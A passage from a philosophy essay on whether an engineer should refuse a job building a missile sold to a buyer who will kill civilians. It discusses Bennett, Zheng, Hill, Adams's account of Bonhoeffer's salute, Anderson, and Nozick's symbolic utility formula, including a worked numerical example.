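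Räikkä's argument applies most clearly to someone who already works for the firm. An engineer who finishes the guidance system has contributed to the missile, and wearing an armband in protest doesn't cancel that. If she had turned the job down, she wouldn't have contributed anything and would have much less to be excused for.

### Can one dissociate from what one never joined?

The engineer also has less to separate herself from. People normally dissociate themselves from groups they belong to, and she has never belonged to the firm, so refusing to join it isn't dissociation in the usual sense.

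One answer is that she belongs to other groups. She is an engineer, and engineers build missiles. She may also be a citizen of the country that allows the firm to export them. McGary says that people often don't realise how strongly they identify with their nation, and that they gain security from it. If her government arms the buyer, she could take a stand against that as a citizen, and turning down the job would be a fitting occasion to do so.

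But this makes the job offer almost irrelevant, because every other citizen has the same membership and the same reason to speak up. It also does not explain why taking the job would compromise the engineer in a way that her neighbour, who repairs bicycles, is not compromised.

Bennett (2023) gives a more useful answer in *Desert and Dissociation*, which is mainly about punishment, blame, and whether wrongdoers deserve to suffer. He argues that what we really need to do in response to a wrong is dissociate ourselves from it, and that someone who had nothing to do with the wrong can become complicit by failing to do so.

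Bennett imagines a man, B, who has few other options and takes a job as a close assistant to a powerful person he knows is a sexual predator. B thinks his employer deserves blame, but he says nothing because he wants to keep the job. He laughs at the employer's jokes and acts as though everything were normal. He feels tainted by this, and Bennett thinks he is right to. The victims could justifiably reproach him for not taking their side. Bennett says B would be a better person if he had never taken the job, or if he left it after openly blaming his employer.

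B's situation before he accepts is very close to the engineer's when the recruiter calls. Neither has joined anything yet or committed the original wrong, but an offer forces each of them to either treat the employer as normal or decline to. The engineer can refuse a connection that would leave her compromised, and she can say why. This is not strictly dissociation, because she never joined the group, but it has the same purpose. Hill's remark about condoning suggests that a person can be associated with what a group does without being a member.

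Bennett also explains why withdrawing suits the occasion. He compares it to other acts that mark something important, such as embracing a daughter who has come home from university. Holding her close captures the fact that she is dear to the parent, and isn't meant to change anything. Christians kneel in church because making themselves low captures their sense of being in the presence of something far above them.

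Bennett concludes that a partial and temporary withdrawal of the respect and goodwill people normally show one another would capture the fact that someone has done a serious wrong. Doing nothing would not mark the wrong at all, and rewarding the wrongdoer would be a strange way to deplore what he did. Forcing him to undergo moral reform would treat him as less than a competent adult. Bennett sees no intelligible connection between the wrong and a flogging, and he thinks permanent exclusion would be out of proportion to all but the very worst wrongs.

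This helps to explain why wearing an armband is no substitute for refusing. An engineer who wears one while building the missile still gives the firm the ordinary cooperation she would give a good employer. Refusing withholds that cooperation, which on Bennett's account makes it a better expression of opposition, and not only because of a convention that people could change.

Bennett's argument does not fully cover her case, because he is concerned with wrongs already committed and the missile has not yet hit anybody. So far, the firm has agreed to supply a buyer who will misuse it. That is bad enough to justify withdrawing from the firm, but she would then be responding to the decision to sell rather than to the deaths.

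Bennett also accepts that the risk of complicity must have limits. Merely failing to blame a stranger who lives far away is unlikely to make him complicit in the stranger's acts. He suspects that the limit depends on whether the wrongdoer's conduct is one's business, but he leaves the details for another time. This approach seems right. The firm's conduct became the engineer's business when it asked for her help, which is why she has more to answer for than the neighbour who repairs bicycles.

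The argument can be harsh on people with little power. Bennett's real-life parallel to B is the racism that Pakistani cricketers faced at Yorkshire County Cricket Club. Rana Naved-ul-Hasan, a former player, said he had ignored systematic taunting because he didn't want to risk his contracts. Bennett describes such players as having to choose between speaking out and accepting a morally compromised position. But the taunts were aimed at Pakistani players, and it would be cruel to blame one of them for staying silent. Any account of who must dissociate themselves should include McGary's allowance for risk and opportunity, which would excuse an engineer who took the missile job because she could not otherwise feed her children.

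*Radical protest and moral justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that a protest should target those responsible and be adequate to the wrong without being excessive. Signs and slogans may be too little against something like apartheid. By that standard, a polite phone call to a recruiter looks like a small response to the deaths of a hundred civilians, so the engineer may have rejected the missile without adequately protesting against it.

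### Good people and bad people

Zheng accepts that dissociation can affect how much blame an individual deserves, but she objects to the attention people pay to it. She argues that when people try to separate themselves from a wrong, they turn the conversation towards which individuals are good or bad and away from the institutions that produce the wrong.

Zheng's title comes from two hashtags. Men who replied "not all men" to women's accounts of sexual violence wanted others to know that they had not committed any. Many of them had made no effort to combat sexism, so they had not dissociated themselves from it. But Zheng thinks the reply does damage even when it comes from a blameless man, because it shifts the discussion to him and away from what the women were describing. She sees a similar problem in some uses of "not my president" after Donald Trump's election in 2016, although she supports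 the resistance to him and thinks its participants deserve praise.

Zheng finds a neater example in a bumper sticker from 1972, when Massachusetts was the only state that voted against Richard Nixon. Some drivers there displayed the slogan "Don't blame me: I'm from Massachusetts." Drawing on the work of the historian Lily Geismer, Zheng describes the liberal suburbs of Boston in that era. Residents signed pledges not to discriminate by race when they sold or rented their homes, but zoning rules allowed only single-family houses on at least an acre of land, which few black families could afford. Residents welcomed a programme that bused in black pupils, one or two to a classroom, but fought plans for affordable housing because they feared it would lower the value of their own homes.

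Zheng contrasts this with Charlotte, North Carolina, where a federal judge ordered the schools to integrate by busing. White residents reacted with death threats and firebombs. But once they realised they could not escape the order, the city worked out a plan that bused pupils in both directions and did not exempt wealthy white families. Because the plan bound everyone, whatever residents thought of one another, Charlotte's schools became more integrated than they had ever been.

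Zheng anticipates the objection that the Boston liberals had not really dissociated themselves, since they kept the benefits of segregation. She replies that hardly anyone will meet a standard that high, because we are all caught up in unjust arrangements. She would rather say that everyone shares responsibility for changing those arrangements, whether or not they are to blame for them. She adds that attempts at dissociation anger the people they are aimed at. Many Trump voters felt that liberals looked down on them as bad people, and this was part of Trump's appeal.

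The best reply begins with Hill's rule that real opposition comes first. Hill agrees with Zheng that if the engineer has a chance of changing the law on arms exports, she should take it. He recommends symbolic protest only when there is no such chance, so in those cases it can't draw effort away from reform.

A person can also dissociate herself without claiming to be good. The drivers in Massachusetts were denying responsibility, but the engineer could say, "My taxes have paid for these weapons for years, and I won't build this one." She would be taking a stand with the victims, as Hill suggests, while admitting partial responsibility. Zheng herself recommends a similar attitude to members of privileged groups, who should acknowledge what their group has done and use their position to help change it.

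Still, the engineer can't control how others interpret her refusal. A newspaper may run a flattering profile of her without mentioning the export licence. Her former classmates at the firm may feel insulted and defend the missile more fiercely than before. Zheng's objection gives her good reason to talk about the sale rather than her conscience, but not to take the job.

### The lesser evil

The case for taking the job is stronger if the engineer could do some good there. Suppose she could delay the missile and save some of its victims by working slowly. She would then be helping to build a weapon that kills civilians, but she would be doing so to prevent a worse result.

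Hill discussed choices of this kind in *Moral purity and the lesser evil*, first published in 1983. He observes that in a morally perfect world, nobody would have to decide whether to do a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. His example is Harry Truman, who apparently saw the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in this way. The bombs would wrong many innocent people, but Truman thought Japan's leaders would otherwise refuse to surrender and cause far more deaths.

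Garcia Gibson (2018), in *Two views on political lesser evil*, takes the labels "purist" and "pragmatist" from Hill's paper. Purists hold that we must never do evil, even to prevent a greater one. Pragmatists hold that we may always do the lesser evil, and perhaps must. Purism is hard to believe, since it would forbid telling a small lie to save someone from a murderer. Hill is not a purist, but he limits pragmatism. On Garcia Gibson's reading, Hill holds that we should do a lesser evil only if it would prevent a substantially greater one.

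Hill gives four reasons for such limits. People want to relate to one another with respect and care, and wronging someone goes against that desire. They also want their acts to express their values. They need to know in advance roughly what their duties are so that they can plan their lives, which they couldn't do if they were always on call to prevent evil. Finally, love and friendship require nearly unconditional commitments, and a promise not to harm a friend unless doing so would prevent something worse elsewhere is too conditional to be one.

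Garcia Gibson rejects the appeals to respect and to expressing one's values because they also count in favour of the lesser evil. By preventing a greater evil, we show respect and care to the people who would have suffered it. If we do nothing, we fail to express the value we place on their lives. So if the engineer could save forty people by taking the job, she could hardly say that refusing it was the best way to express her concern for the victims.

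But the argument assumes that we can add up respect across people. Someone who kills one man to save two others has shown concern for the two, but that concern does not extend to the man he killed. Garcia Gibson says elsewhere in the paper that killing one person is not justified if it saves only five. He treats this as part of working out which evil is greater, whereas Hill treats it as a limit on doing the lesser evil. In practice they would often reach the same decision.

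Garcia Gibson accepts Hill's other two reasons in ordinary life but not in politics. Politicians have chosen a job that keeps them on call, and everyone knows their families and friends will suffer for it. They may not give their relatives special treatment, and in his view they also may not let a greater evil happen in order to protect their private lives. So he believes they must always do the lesser evil. He doesn't think this gives politicians licence to do what would be wrong for anyone else to do, only that they have fewer excuses for standing aside.

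This view is reasonable for people in public office, but not for everyone who takes a political stand. The minister who licenses the missile has accepted responsibility for the country's arms exports. If she could cut the sale in half by staying in office and signing the licence, Garcia Gibson would say that she must not resign to avoid taking part. The engineer has accepted no such role and is free to consider what kind of work she wants to do with her life. An open-ended duty to slow down bad projects from inside would leave her little of that freedom.

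In the original example neither choice prevents any deaths, so a pragmatist who counts only deaths has no reason to tell her to take the job. Even a small reason to dissociate herself could then be enough to justify refusing. If she could save forty people by working there, refusing would probably fall outside Hill's own limit, because forty deaths are a substantially greater evil by almost any measure.

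## Robert Adams on standing for the good when one is powerless

Hill proposed that symbolic protesters aim to dissociate themselves from evil. Adams asks the more basic question of what is good about taking a stand that will probably achieve nothing.

Adams begins with martyrdom. The word comes from the Greek for "witness", and a martyr in his sense is someone who testifies to what she believes and suffers substantially because other people oppose her cause. She need not die for it. But a man who ruins himself building a monument to a hero everyone admires is not a martyr, because nobody opposes him.

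The early Church told Christians never to deny their faith or offer a pagan sacrifice, whatever the threat and even if refusing was unlikely to do any good. Yet a Christian could have burned a pinch of incense to the emperor's guardian spirit and kept the faith in her heart. Even if God commanded her to refuse, we would still want to know why God would ask anyone to suffer for nothing. Adams therefore looks for a reason that people of any religion, or none, could accept.

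### A salute in a café

On 17 June 1940 the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer, a leader of the resistance to Hitler in Germany's Protestant church, was sitting outside a seaside café with his friend Eberhard Bethge when a loudspeaker announced that France had surrendered. People jumped up, some onto chairs, and sang patriotic and Nazi songs with their arms outstretched. Bonhoeffer raised his arm in the Hitler salute. Bethge stood dazed, and Bonhoeffer asked him in a whisper if he was crazy and told him to raise his arm too. Bonhoeffer later told him that they would now have to run risks for very different things, but not for that salute.

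Bethge, who became Bonhoeffer's biographer, saw this as a change of strategy. Bonhoeffer had opposed the Nazis publicly in the 1930s and suffered for it. During the war he joined a conspiracy inside the German state and took a post in military intelligence. According to the Flossenbürg Memorial, his official task was to use his contacts abroad for counterespionage, but he used the post to seek Allied support for the resistance. The Gestapo arrested him in April 1943, and the Nazis executed him near the end of the war. Adams remarks that what Bonhoeffer died for was heroic but not martyrdom, because a conspirator has to hide the beliefs that a martyr declares.

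Adams would like the story of Bonhoeffer's life better without the salute, though he does not say that Bonhoeffer should have kept his arm down. He expects most of us to feel that refusing would also have been admirable. To feel this, we need only believe that Nazism was a great evil. We don't need to be religious or to think that a silent protest in a café would have done any good, and Adams doubts that it would have.

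Adams argues that the refuser's protection of his own character does not fully explain why we admire him. Giving the salute, he says, would harm a man's moral life only if he saw it as a betrayal of his ideals, and we still need to know why he should see it that way. Glover's point that doing work one despises wears away self-respect has the same problem, since the engineer would feel disgust at building the missile only if she already thought there was something bad about taking part.

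Truthfulness does not seem to explain why we admire a refusal to salute, even though a man who salutes a regime he hates is pretending. Bonhoeffer told many lies as a conspirator, and Adams finds most of them much easier to accept than the salute. Adams also imagines someone so truthful that he will not use forged identity papers to escape from the Nazis. If we admire this at all, we admire it much less than a refusal to salute, because giving the salute means taking a side and giving an official a false name does not.

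The salute and the forged papers both deceived Nazis, so even if Nazis have no right to the truth, that doesn't explain why the salute seems worse. A better explanation is that each raised arm puts pressure on everyone else in the café. That may be part of what troubles us, but one arm more or less in a cheering crowd would hardly have mattered.

### From virtue to symbolic acts

Adams's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

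1. A major part of virtue is being for what is good and against what is bad.
2. Expressing loyalty to something good, or opposition to something bad, is a way of being for it or against it.
3. People can express such loyalty or opposition through symbolic acts, even when these have no good results.
4. So a symbolic act can be morally good apart from its results.

Adams's claim that being for the good is morally good, whether or not it has any effect, is easy to believe. Suppose two men hear of a massacre in a distant country that neither can do anything about. One is horrified and the other is delighted. Most people would think worse of the delighted man, although he has harmed nobody.

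It is harder to show that expressing an attitude is a way of having it. A critic could say that the engineer's opposition is what matters, and that her refusal only reports it. Adams replies that wanting to find significant ways of being for something is an important part of loving it. A man who says he loves his brother but never wants to visit him, write to him or stand up for him does not love him. Similarly, someone who hates an evil has a reason to oppose it in whatever ways she can find. Adams calls symbolic action "prima facie rational" for such people, meaning that it makes sense unless there is a stronger reason against it.

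This explains why someone who hates the missile would want to refuse. The critic may answer that her hatred would be just as real if she kept it to herself.

### Opposition that stays private

Adams thinks that people can oppose an evil without openly expressing their opposition, but not easily. Someone who tells even a few friends that she hates Nazism has taken a stand. If persecution then forces her to hide every outward sign of her views, she may be justified in hiding them. But after a while, he says, she may begin to wonder "how much reality there is" in her opposition, and whether she only wishes she were opposed.

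She might be losing track of what she thinks, or her opposition might be fading. Davis offers some support for the first possibility without appealing to religion. He argues that people need symbols to represent who they are to themselves as well as to others, and that these symbols help them control their own agency. The second possibility is a psychological prediction, and Adams gives no evidence for it beyond the example. Bonhoeffer hid his views from the authorities for years and remained an opponent. But he hadn't suppressed every expression of them, since Bethge knew what he thought and Bonhoeffer was also working to bring the regime down.

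Adams's point gives the engineer some reason to turn down the missile job. Bonhoeffer's example suggests that even a little private expression can matter a great deal, so she could build the missile and tell her friends how much she hates it. But Bonhoeffer spent his working hours helping a conspiracy, whereas she would spend hers on the guidance system. After a year, she might well doubt whether she really opposed the missile. She would have less reason to refuse the job if she were secretly slowing the project.

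People who do act on their convictions can lose heart too. In *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making*, Chignell imagines a shopper called Hope who won't buy goods that she believes companies produce immorally. Some of her reasons don't depend on results, such as the symbolic value of "standing with the good". These reasons still hold when she discovers that supply chains are too big for her purchases to affect. But the discovery depresses her, and she eventually loses the resolve to do what she still thinks is right. Chignell calls this despair. He finds the same danger in Immanuel Kant's description of a righteous man without faith, who works for justice in a world full of deceit and violence. Kant thought such a man could not keep going unless he came to believe in God.

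There is little evidence about actual shoppers. Chignell mentions survey figures publicised by the North American Meat Institute, an industry body. About 5 per cent of Americans call themselves vegetarians, and around 65 per cent of those admit, when pressed, to having eaten meat in the past day. They may have despaired of changing the meat industry, or they may simply like meat, and Chignell accepts that finding out would take proper studies. A boycott also tests people's resolve at every meal, whereas the engineer may have to refuse only once.

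### What ethics can offer the helpless

Adams's most original argument concerns people who can do little about the evils around them. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce for everyone, can give a person useful advice only if she can estimate fairly reliably how likely her options are to lead to various results, and if at least one option has a significant chance of making things substantially better. Adams suspects that Bonhoeffer couldn't have improved the outcome much and couldn't reliably estimate his chances of doing so.

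Adams thinks that most modern ethical theories, not just utilitarianism, offer nothing to powerless people. Most religions have plenty of advice for them, and the ancient Stoics were famous for theirs. He blames the modern habit of treating ethics only as a guide to action, when it should also be about living well. Everyone starts and ends life helpless. In between, people may face a disease or a dictatorship that they can adapt to but not defeat. Even lucky people cannot affect most of the events they ought to care about.

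Adams holds that the helpless can still be for the good and against evil by expressing their loyalties symbolically. Martyrdom is an especially important possibility for persecuted minorities and prisoners in concentration camps. In a gentler example, most of us can't do much to cure a sick friend, so we send cards and flowers. These may cheer him up, but only because he is glad that his friends are on his side, so Adams concludes that the symbolic value comes first.

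Sending flowers to a dying patient is a good example because hardly anyone finds such gestures puzzling. But the patient usually sees the flowers, so sending them also communicates something. A stricter test would be flowers that arrive after he has lost consciousness for the last time. Many people would still be glad they had sent them, and not only because the family might notice. That supports the idea that an act can have expressive value even when nobody receives the message.

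A utilitarian would tell the helpless that if nothing they do will make any difference to anyone else, they may as well spare themselves trouble, so Bonhoeffer should salute. This advice may be right, but the utilitarian can't easily explain why we would admire someone who ignored it. Adams doesn't claim to have refuted utilitarianism. He allows that utilitarians might be able to count symbolic value as a special sort of benefit, but he doubts that it would fit naturally into their calculations.

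### How far symbolic value goes

Adams does not think people should always choose the symbolic act. One limit is that its expected consequences can be "too costly to the concerns it is supposed to attest". This limit concerns harm to the cause, not to the person who takes the stand. If the Nazis had shot a man for keeping his arm down, his refusal would still have been a way of opposing Nazism. But if he had known that refusing would expose a plot to overthrow Hitler, it would have been a poor way to oppose Hitler.

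Adams applies this to Bonhoeffer. If posing as a Nazi gave him a unique opportunity to ensure that a conspiracy would bring down the regime, refusing the salute would have been irresponsible. If there was no realistic hope of resistance inside Germany, refusing might have been the best available way of being against Nazism. Adams thinks the truth was probably between these two cases, and closer to hopeless than Bonhoeffer could believe.

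Adams also argues that symbolic acts should not replace useful ones. When people can realistically do significant good or prevent significant harm, those who love the good will usually, and rightly, think this more important than purely symbolic expression. He recalls the biblical prophets who condemned worship by people who did nothing for justice. In most situations, he says, symbolic expression alone does not amount to loving the good, or to loving anything. So if the engineer refused the missile job and then ignored everyone she could help, her refusal would be weak evidence that she cared about the victims.

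Hill's condition, as Zheng reports it, is stricter than Adams's. Adams asks only that the engineer not choose the gesture when she should be doing something more useful.

Adams doubts that any general rule can tell people how to oppose an evil they can't defeat. He doesn't think his argument implies that Bonhoeffer, if he really was powerless, should have refused to salute, because a conspirator is also against the regime, even if his plot is hopeless and he knows it. He says the way a person should take is "a matter of vocation".

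Adams says more about vocation in his book *Finite and Infinite Goods* (1999), which has a chapter on symbolic value. In *Precis of Finite and Infinite Goods* (2002), he explains that nobody can seriously care about more than a few of the things worth caring about. To stay sane and focused, people need to see some of these as particularly theirs to love. In his view, a vocation consists of goods that God invites or commands a particular person to love.

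Adams's theory therefore doesn't settle whether the engineer should take the job. It gives her a reason to refuse, but she could also oppose the missile by accepting and secretly slowing the work, much as Bonhoeffer took a post in the intelligence service of a regime he wanted to destroy. This will frustrate anyone looking for a rule, but a rule strict enough to require refusal would condemn Bonhoeffer, which seems worse.

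### The argument without God

The last part of Adams's essay is about worship. In practice, he says, people can promote only scattered fragments of the good, such as by being kind to someone on the way to work, but in worship they can symbolically be for the good as a whole. He adds that an all-powerful God could bring about any result without human help, except our freely given allegiance. A reader who doesn't believe in God can't accept this point, and may wonder whether the rest of the argument depends on it.

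Adams's case for standing for the good mostly doesn't depend on belief in God. He says in a note that he assumes only that it is morally good to be for the good, and probably also that moral goodness is more than a means to something else. He argues similarly in *Responses* (2002), replying to the philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Susan Wolf, who had asked how much his ethics depends on God. He says that people of different faiths and of none largely share the practices through which they form ethical beliefs. He brings in God mainly to explain what goodness is, not to discover which things are good. Internet Infidels' *Review of Finite and Infinite Goods* (2006) questions his assumption that God exists but still calls his account of symbolic value insightful.

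The idea of a vocation is harder to keep without God, because the engineer then needs another explanation of why this missile, among the world's thousands of weapons, is hers to oppose. Bennett's suggestion about what counts as one's business could provide one, since the firm asked for her help with this missile.

Richard Boyd's *Finite beings, finite goods* (2003) challenged Adams's book from a naturalist position, on which goodness is part of the natural world and we can learn about it much as scientists learn about other things. Boyd is also an indirect consequentialist about acts, which means he judges an act by whether the social practices with the best results allow it, rather than by the act's own results.

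Adams (2003), in *Anti-Consequentialism and the Transcendence of the Good*, quotes Boyd's belief that our problems in caring for each other "stem largely from unfortunate features of social, economic, and political structures". Boyd infers that moral theory is largely a branch of political economy. If he is right, we should treat much of people's helplessness as a fault in their institutions and try to repair it, rather than teaching them to live with it.

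Adams replies that much helplessness would remain after any reform. Even in a social paradise, people would die, lose arguments and take risks that failed. He suspects that Boyd mainly hopes to reduce political helplessness, so he considers his own position. Adams is well educated, has extensive political rights and can afford to give money to political causes, yet his influence seems to him "pretty puny". In a fairer world it would probably be even smaller, because he has more than his share. There were about six billion people with many conflicting views when he wrote this, and because free people will always disagree, they can't all get their way.

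This reply is strong because dividing power equally among billions of people leaves each with almost none. Boyd could say that people become powerful by acting together, as workers do in a union. But one member's contribution rarely decides whether a strike succeeds, so each member still needs some reason to join.

An indirect consequentialist can say that the engineer has a reason to refuse because it is good for engineers in general to refuse such work, even though her own refusal changes nothing. Adams finds this less inspiring than the thought of standing for the good, unless the two thoughts are really the same. But an uninspiring reason can still be correct. Besides, Hope, in Chignell's example, believes that she is standing with the good and despairs anyway.

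Adams has a better argument against the consequentialist part of Boyd's view. He sees no reason why the value of consequences alone should determine, even indirectly, the moral value of what people do and feel. He thinks we already value being for the good partly for its own sake in practice, and our reaction to the café story suggests that he is right. Adams and Boyd also agree that a naturalist need not be a consequentialist. An atheist who thinks goodness is wholly natural could therefore accept the argument for symbolic value, provided she did not think only results matter.

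Boyd also seems to have read Adams as blaming people who decline to make a symbolic protest when they are sure it will do no good. Adams says he meant only to explain why we admire those who do protest. He also thinks people have a duty to take part in politics to an extent that suits their situation, rather than give up on it and settle for gestures. But he thinks few can expect to find the main moral significance of their lives in politics.

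### Is the engineer helpless?

Unlike a prisoner in a concentration camp, the engineer can vote, campaign, donate money and take another job, perhaps designing hospital scanners. It may therefore seem odd to apply a theory meant for the powerless to her case.

But Adams is concerned with particular goods and evils that people are "relatively powerless to accomplish or prevent", and someone can be powerless over one thing while having plenty of power over others. Suppose a nurse helps strangers all day while her brother is dying in another country. Her work doesn't make it pointless to write to him. Similarly, the engineer can be for the sick by designing scanners, but that isn't a way of being against the missile, which by assumption she can't stop.

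But modern ethical theories give her more guidance than they gave Bonhoeffer, who could hardly estimate the results of anything he did. She knows that the missile will be the same whoever builds it, and she has a fair idea of what she could achieve elsewhere. A utilitarian can tell her to take whichever job would let her do the most good. If that is the scanner job, the utilitarian and Adams both give her a reason to turn down the missile job.

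They may disagree if the missile job would let her do more good. Suppose it pays far more and, like MacAskill's petrochemical engineer, she would donate the difference. If the money went to a clinic for civilians wounded in the war, her refusal would express concern for the civilians but leave some of them without treatment. This counts heavily against refusing on Adams's own view, because he says that preventing significant harm should usually seem more important than a purely symbolic act. He doesn't say how much harm is significant or when the exceptions arise. She should probably take the job unless it is forbidden for some other reason, such as Cholbi's.

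Few people offered such a job have a plan like that and would stick to it. If the engineer would spend the extra money on a bigger house, the civilians lose nothing when she refuses, and Adams's limits give her no reason to accept.

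## Can expression be a reason to act?

Adams argued that it is good to express opposition to an evil, but the engineer still has to decide how much this matters compared with a larger salary or a clinic for the wounded. Standard theories of rational choice have no obvious place for the value of expression. According to them, she should multiply the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the results, and choose the option with the higher total. The missile will kill the same people whether or not she builds it, so their deaths cancel out and she has only the salaries to compare.

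### Why outcomes matter

Elizabeth Anderson, who later wrote with Pildes about public meaning, rejected this way of thinking in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). On her theory, an act is rational if it adequately expresses rational attitudes towards people and things. Piper's *Making Sense of Value* (1996) sets out the theory before criticising it. For Anderson, something is valuable if it makes sense for someone to value it. Valuing it involves a set of attitudes, with standards for what one notices, feels, wants and does. Parents who love their children are proud when the children do well, alarmed when they are in danger, and ready to rescue them. We would not say that parents loved their children if they were proud of the children's successes but merely sorry about the danger.

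On this theory, outcomes matter mostly because people and things matter. A woman wants her sick brother to recover because she loves him. A change in attitude can also change what it makes sense to value, even when nothing else has changed. In one of Anderson's examples, a woman cherishes an ugly bracelet because a friend gave it to her. If the two become enemies, it makes sense for her to stop cherishing it, even though the bracelet is the same.

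This helps the engineer, who wants fewer civilians to die because she cares about them. She still cares about them if she can't reduce the number of deaths, and it would be strange if her concern had no bearing on whether she spends her days guiding a missile towards them. Suppose a gang is going to burgle a woman's house and will get in with or without her brother's help. Most people would think his love for her gives him a reason to stay out of it. Perhaps they think helping would violate her rights, which is a different objection. But they would probably also wonder how he could treat his own sister like that, which is a complaint about the attitude his act expresses.

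Nor does Anderson's theory let the engineer ignore results, because saving people is usually the best way to express concern for them.

Piper objects mainly to Anderson's further claim that people can value something in a particular way only if their society has norms for expressing that kind of value. To honour someone, for example, a person has to do what counts as honouring, such as applauding or showing deference. Piper accepts this for honouring, which is a public performance much like promising, but not for love or admiration. In a television advertisement, a man takes a woman to a candlelit dinner and hands her what looks like a ring box, but it contains a pin with a clown's face on it. He may have meant that he loves her sense of humour, or that he is a clown and is giving her himself. He has expressed his feelings badly, but he may still have them.

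Anderson's own remarks support the objection. She says that if a society lacks the norms its members need to express values they endorse on reflection, the rational thing to do is to invent some. If so, people must be able to hold those values before the norms exist.

This matters for refusal because the first people to refuse something usually live among others who see nothing wrong with it. The engineer might live in a country where nobody has ever turned down weapons work on moral grounds, and her neighbours might think she is ill. If valuing the civilians in this way required a shared practice of expressing it, she could not yet be valuing them that way. That conclusion would be absurd, since she has just given up a good job for their sake.

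Piper describes a man who has lived in three cultures and fits into none of them. He values solitude for reasons that nobody around him would accept, and he no longer thinks explaining himself is worthwhile. Piper argues that his values can still be rational if he can explain them by his experiences, can give them as reasons for his actions, and holds them coherently. It is hard to see how a society's values could change without people like him.

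These conditions are easy to meet, and a thoughtful fanatic might meet all of them. Piper admits that meeting them doesn't make anyone's values morally acceptable. So the engineer doesn't need her neighbours' approval, but the attitude she expresses must still be good, as concern for civilians who are about to be killed clearly is.

Anderson gives the engineer a reason to refuse but no way to measure how strong it is. She thinks some goods have no common measure, so it makes no sense to maximise their value. The engineer may agree and still want to know how large a donation to the clinic would justify taking the job.

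### Adding symbols to the sum

Nozick (1991) gives a quantitative answer in *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, lectures whose material reappeared in his book *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He starts from Freud's patients. A compulsive hand-washer gets no cleaner after the tenth wash, but washing stands for getting rid of guilt, which he badly wants, so he treats the washing as though it had some of the same value. Decision theorists use "utility" for how much a person values something, and they already allow an act to take on the utility of what it causes. Nozick adds that an act can also take on the utility of what it stands for, which he calls its symbolic utility.

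Such behaviour can be harmful, as it is for the hand-washer, but Nozick doesn't think it is always irrational. A romantic gesture is valuable largely for what it stands for, and people who treat others with respect are "on the side of" what is valuable. He imagines someone objecting that only what actually happens counts, because that is the bottom line, and asks why this line should be better than all the others. The engineer's critic can answer that what actually happens includes whether the civilians live or die. That is a good reason to give results a lot of weight, but it doesn't rule out giving symbols some weight too.

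Nozick's formula also includes evidence, because decision theorists disagree about whether to judge an act by what it causes or by what it indicates. He made the dispute famous with a puzzle from the physicist William Newcomb. A being who predicts people's choices almost perfectly offers a player two boxes, and she may take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that she would take both. The money is already in place, so she will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the second one contains. Yet if the being is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the second box would average $990,000, while those who take both would average $11,000.

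Nozick thinks that hardly anyone fully trusts either argument. People who would normally take both boxes lose confidence when the first contains only a dollar, and people who would take one lose confidence when the first contains $900,000. He concludes that each argument has some legitimate force, and that a rational person gives some weight to both. With symbols included, the "decision value" of an act A is:

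DV(A) = Wc × CEU(A) + We × EEU(A) + Ws × SU(A)

- CEU is causally expected utility. For each possible outcome, multiply its utility by a probability that reflects only the act's influence on it, then add up the results.
- EEU is evidentially expected utility. The calculation is the same, except that it uses the probability of each outcome given that the person does the act, even if the act has no influence on it.
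- SU is symbolic utility, which comes from what the act stands for.
- Wc, We and Ws are the weights the person gives to these considerations.

An act that causes something is usually also evidence of it, so the same benefit could count twice. To avoid this, Nozick suggests excluding from EEU whatever CEU covers, and from SU whatever CEU or EEU covers.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the engineer gives a weight of 0.6 to what her choice causes, 0.2 to what it is evidence of, and 0.2 to what it symbolizes. If she accepts the job, she will donate part of the larger salary to the clinic, which is worth 10 units. If she refuses, she causes no comparable good. But engineers with her training tend to decide alike, so her refusal would be evidence that others are turning down similar work at firms that can't easily replace them. They will never hear of her choice, so she doesn't influence them,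 but this evidence is worth 5 units. She also sees refusing as standing with the civilians, which is worth 20 units, and accepting as siding with the people who will kill them, which is worth minus 20.

| | Causal (weight 0.6) | Evidential (weight 0.2) | Symbolic (weight 0.2) | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 10 | 0 | −20 | 6 + 0 − 4 = 2 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 |

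She should therefore refuse, even though accepting would do more good. If her donation did 15 units of good instead of 10, the value of accepting would be 9 − 4 = 5, and the options would tie. With any larger donation, she should take the job. Under Nozick's formula, a symbolic reason can outweigh modest benefits but not large ones, which is roughly what Adams recommended without numbers.

Some readers will find the evidential term absurd, as Nozick once did. He imagined a gene that causes a disease and also inclines people towards a certain career. Avoiding the career would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't protect anyone from the disease. The engineer can drop this term without changing the result, because refusing would still score higher, 4 to 2.

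The result depends much more on the minus 20. People don't usually think that taking a job expresses support for the employer's products. If accepting had no symbolic meaning, its symbolic score would be 0 and its decision value would be 6, one point more than refusing. In this example, the engineer has enough reason to refuse only if accepting is a symbolic act too.

The tie at 15 units also holds only if the meaning of accepting doesn't change as the donation grows. That is doubtful, because an engineer who takes the job to pay for the victims' treatment isn't clearly siding with their killers. A large donation may therefore strengthen the case for accepting both through its effects and by changing what accepting expresses.

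She also cannot discount symbols by probability as she would discount results. Nozick points out that a one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic utility, and may not symbolise the goal at all. If there were only a one-in-ten chance that the buyer would use the missile on civilians, the expected number of deaths would fall by nine-tenths, but refusing might still symbolise just as much, or it might start to look like fussiness.

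### Who sets the weights?

Nozick doesn't say what the weights should be. He writes that he would welcome a theory that fixed or limited them, and he allows that a person might use different weights for different kinds of decision. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the engineer's original scores would give 6 for accepting and 2.5 for refusing, so she should take the job. She can't learn from the formula which weights are right, so she couldn't use it to show that a colleague who gave symbols no weight was mistaken.

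The formula still helps locate a disagreement. Two people who argue about whether the engineer should refuse may differ over how much good the clinic would do, what accepting stands for, or how much symbols matter. Visiting the clinic could settle how much good it would do, but not how much symbols matter.

Nozick suspects that governments keep some anti-drug measures because they symbolise reducing drug use, whatever they achieve. He says that when an act has a good meaning but terrible effects, a rational person looks for a less destructive act that is nearly as satisfying as a symbol. If the engineer's refusal would make the clinic lose its funding, she should at least consider whether she could stand with the civilians in some other way. But Nozick doesn't think that symbols must always give way to results.

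### Is it only a preference?

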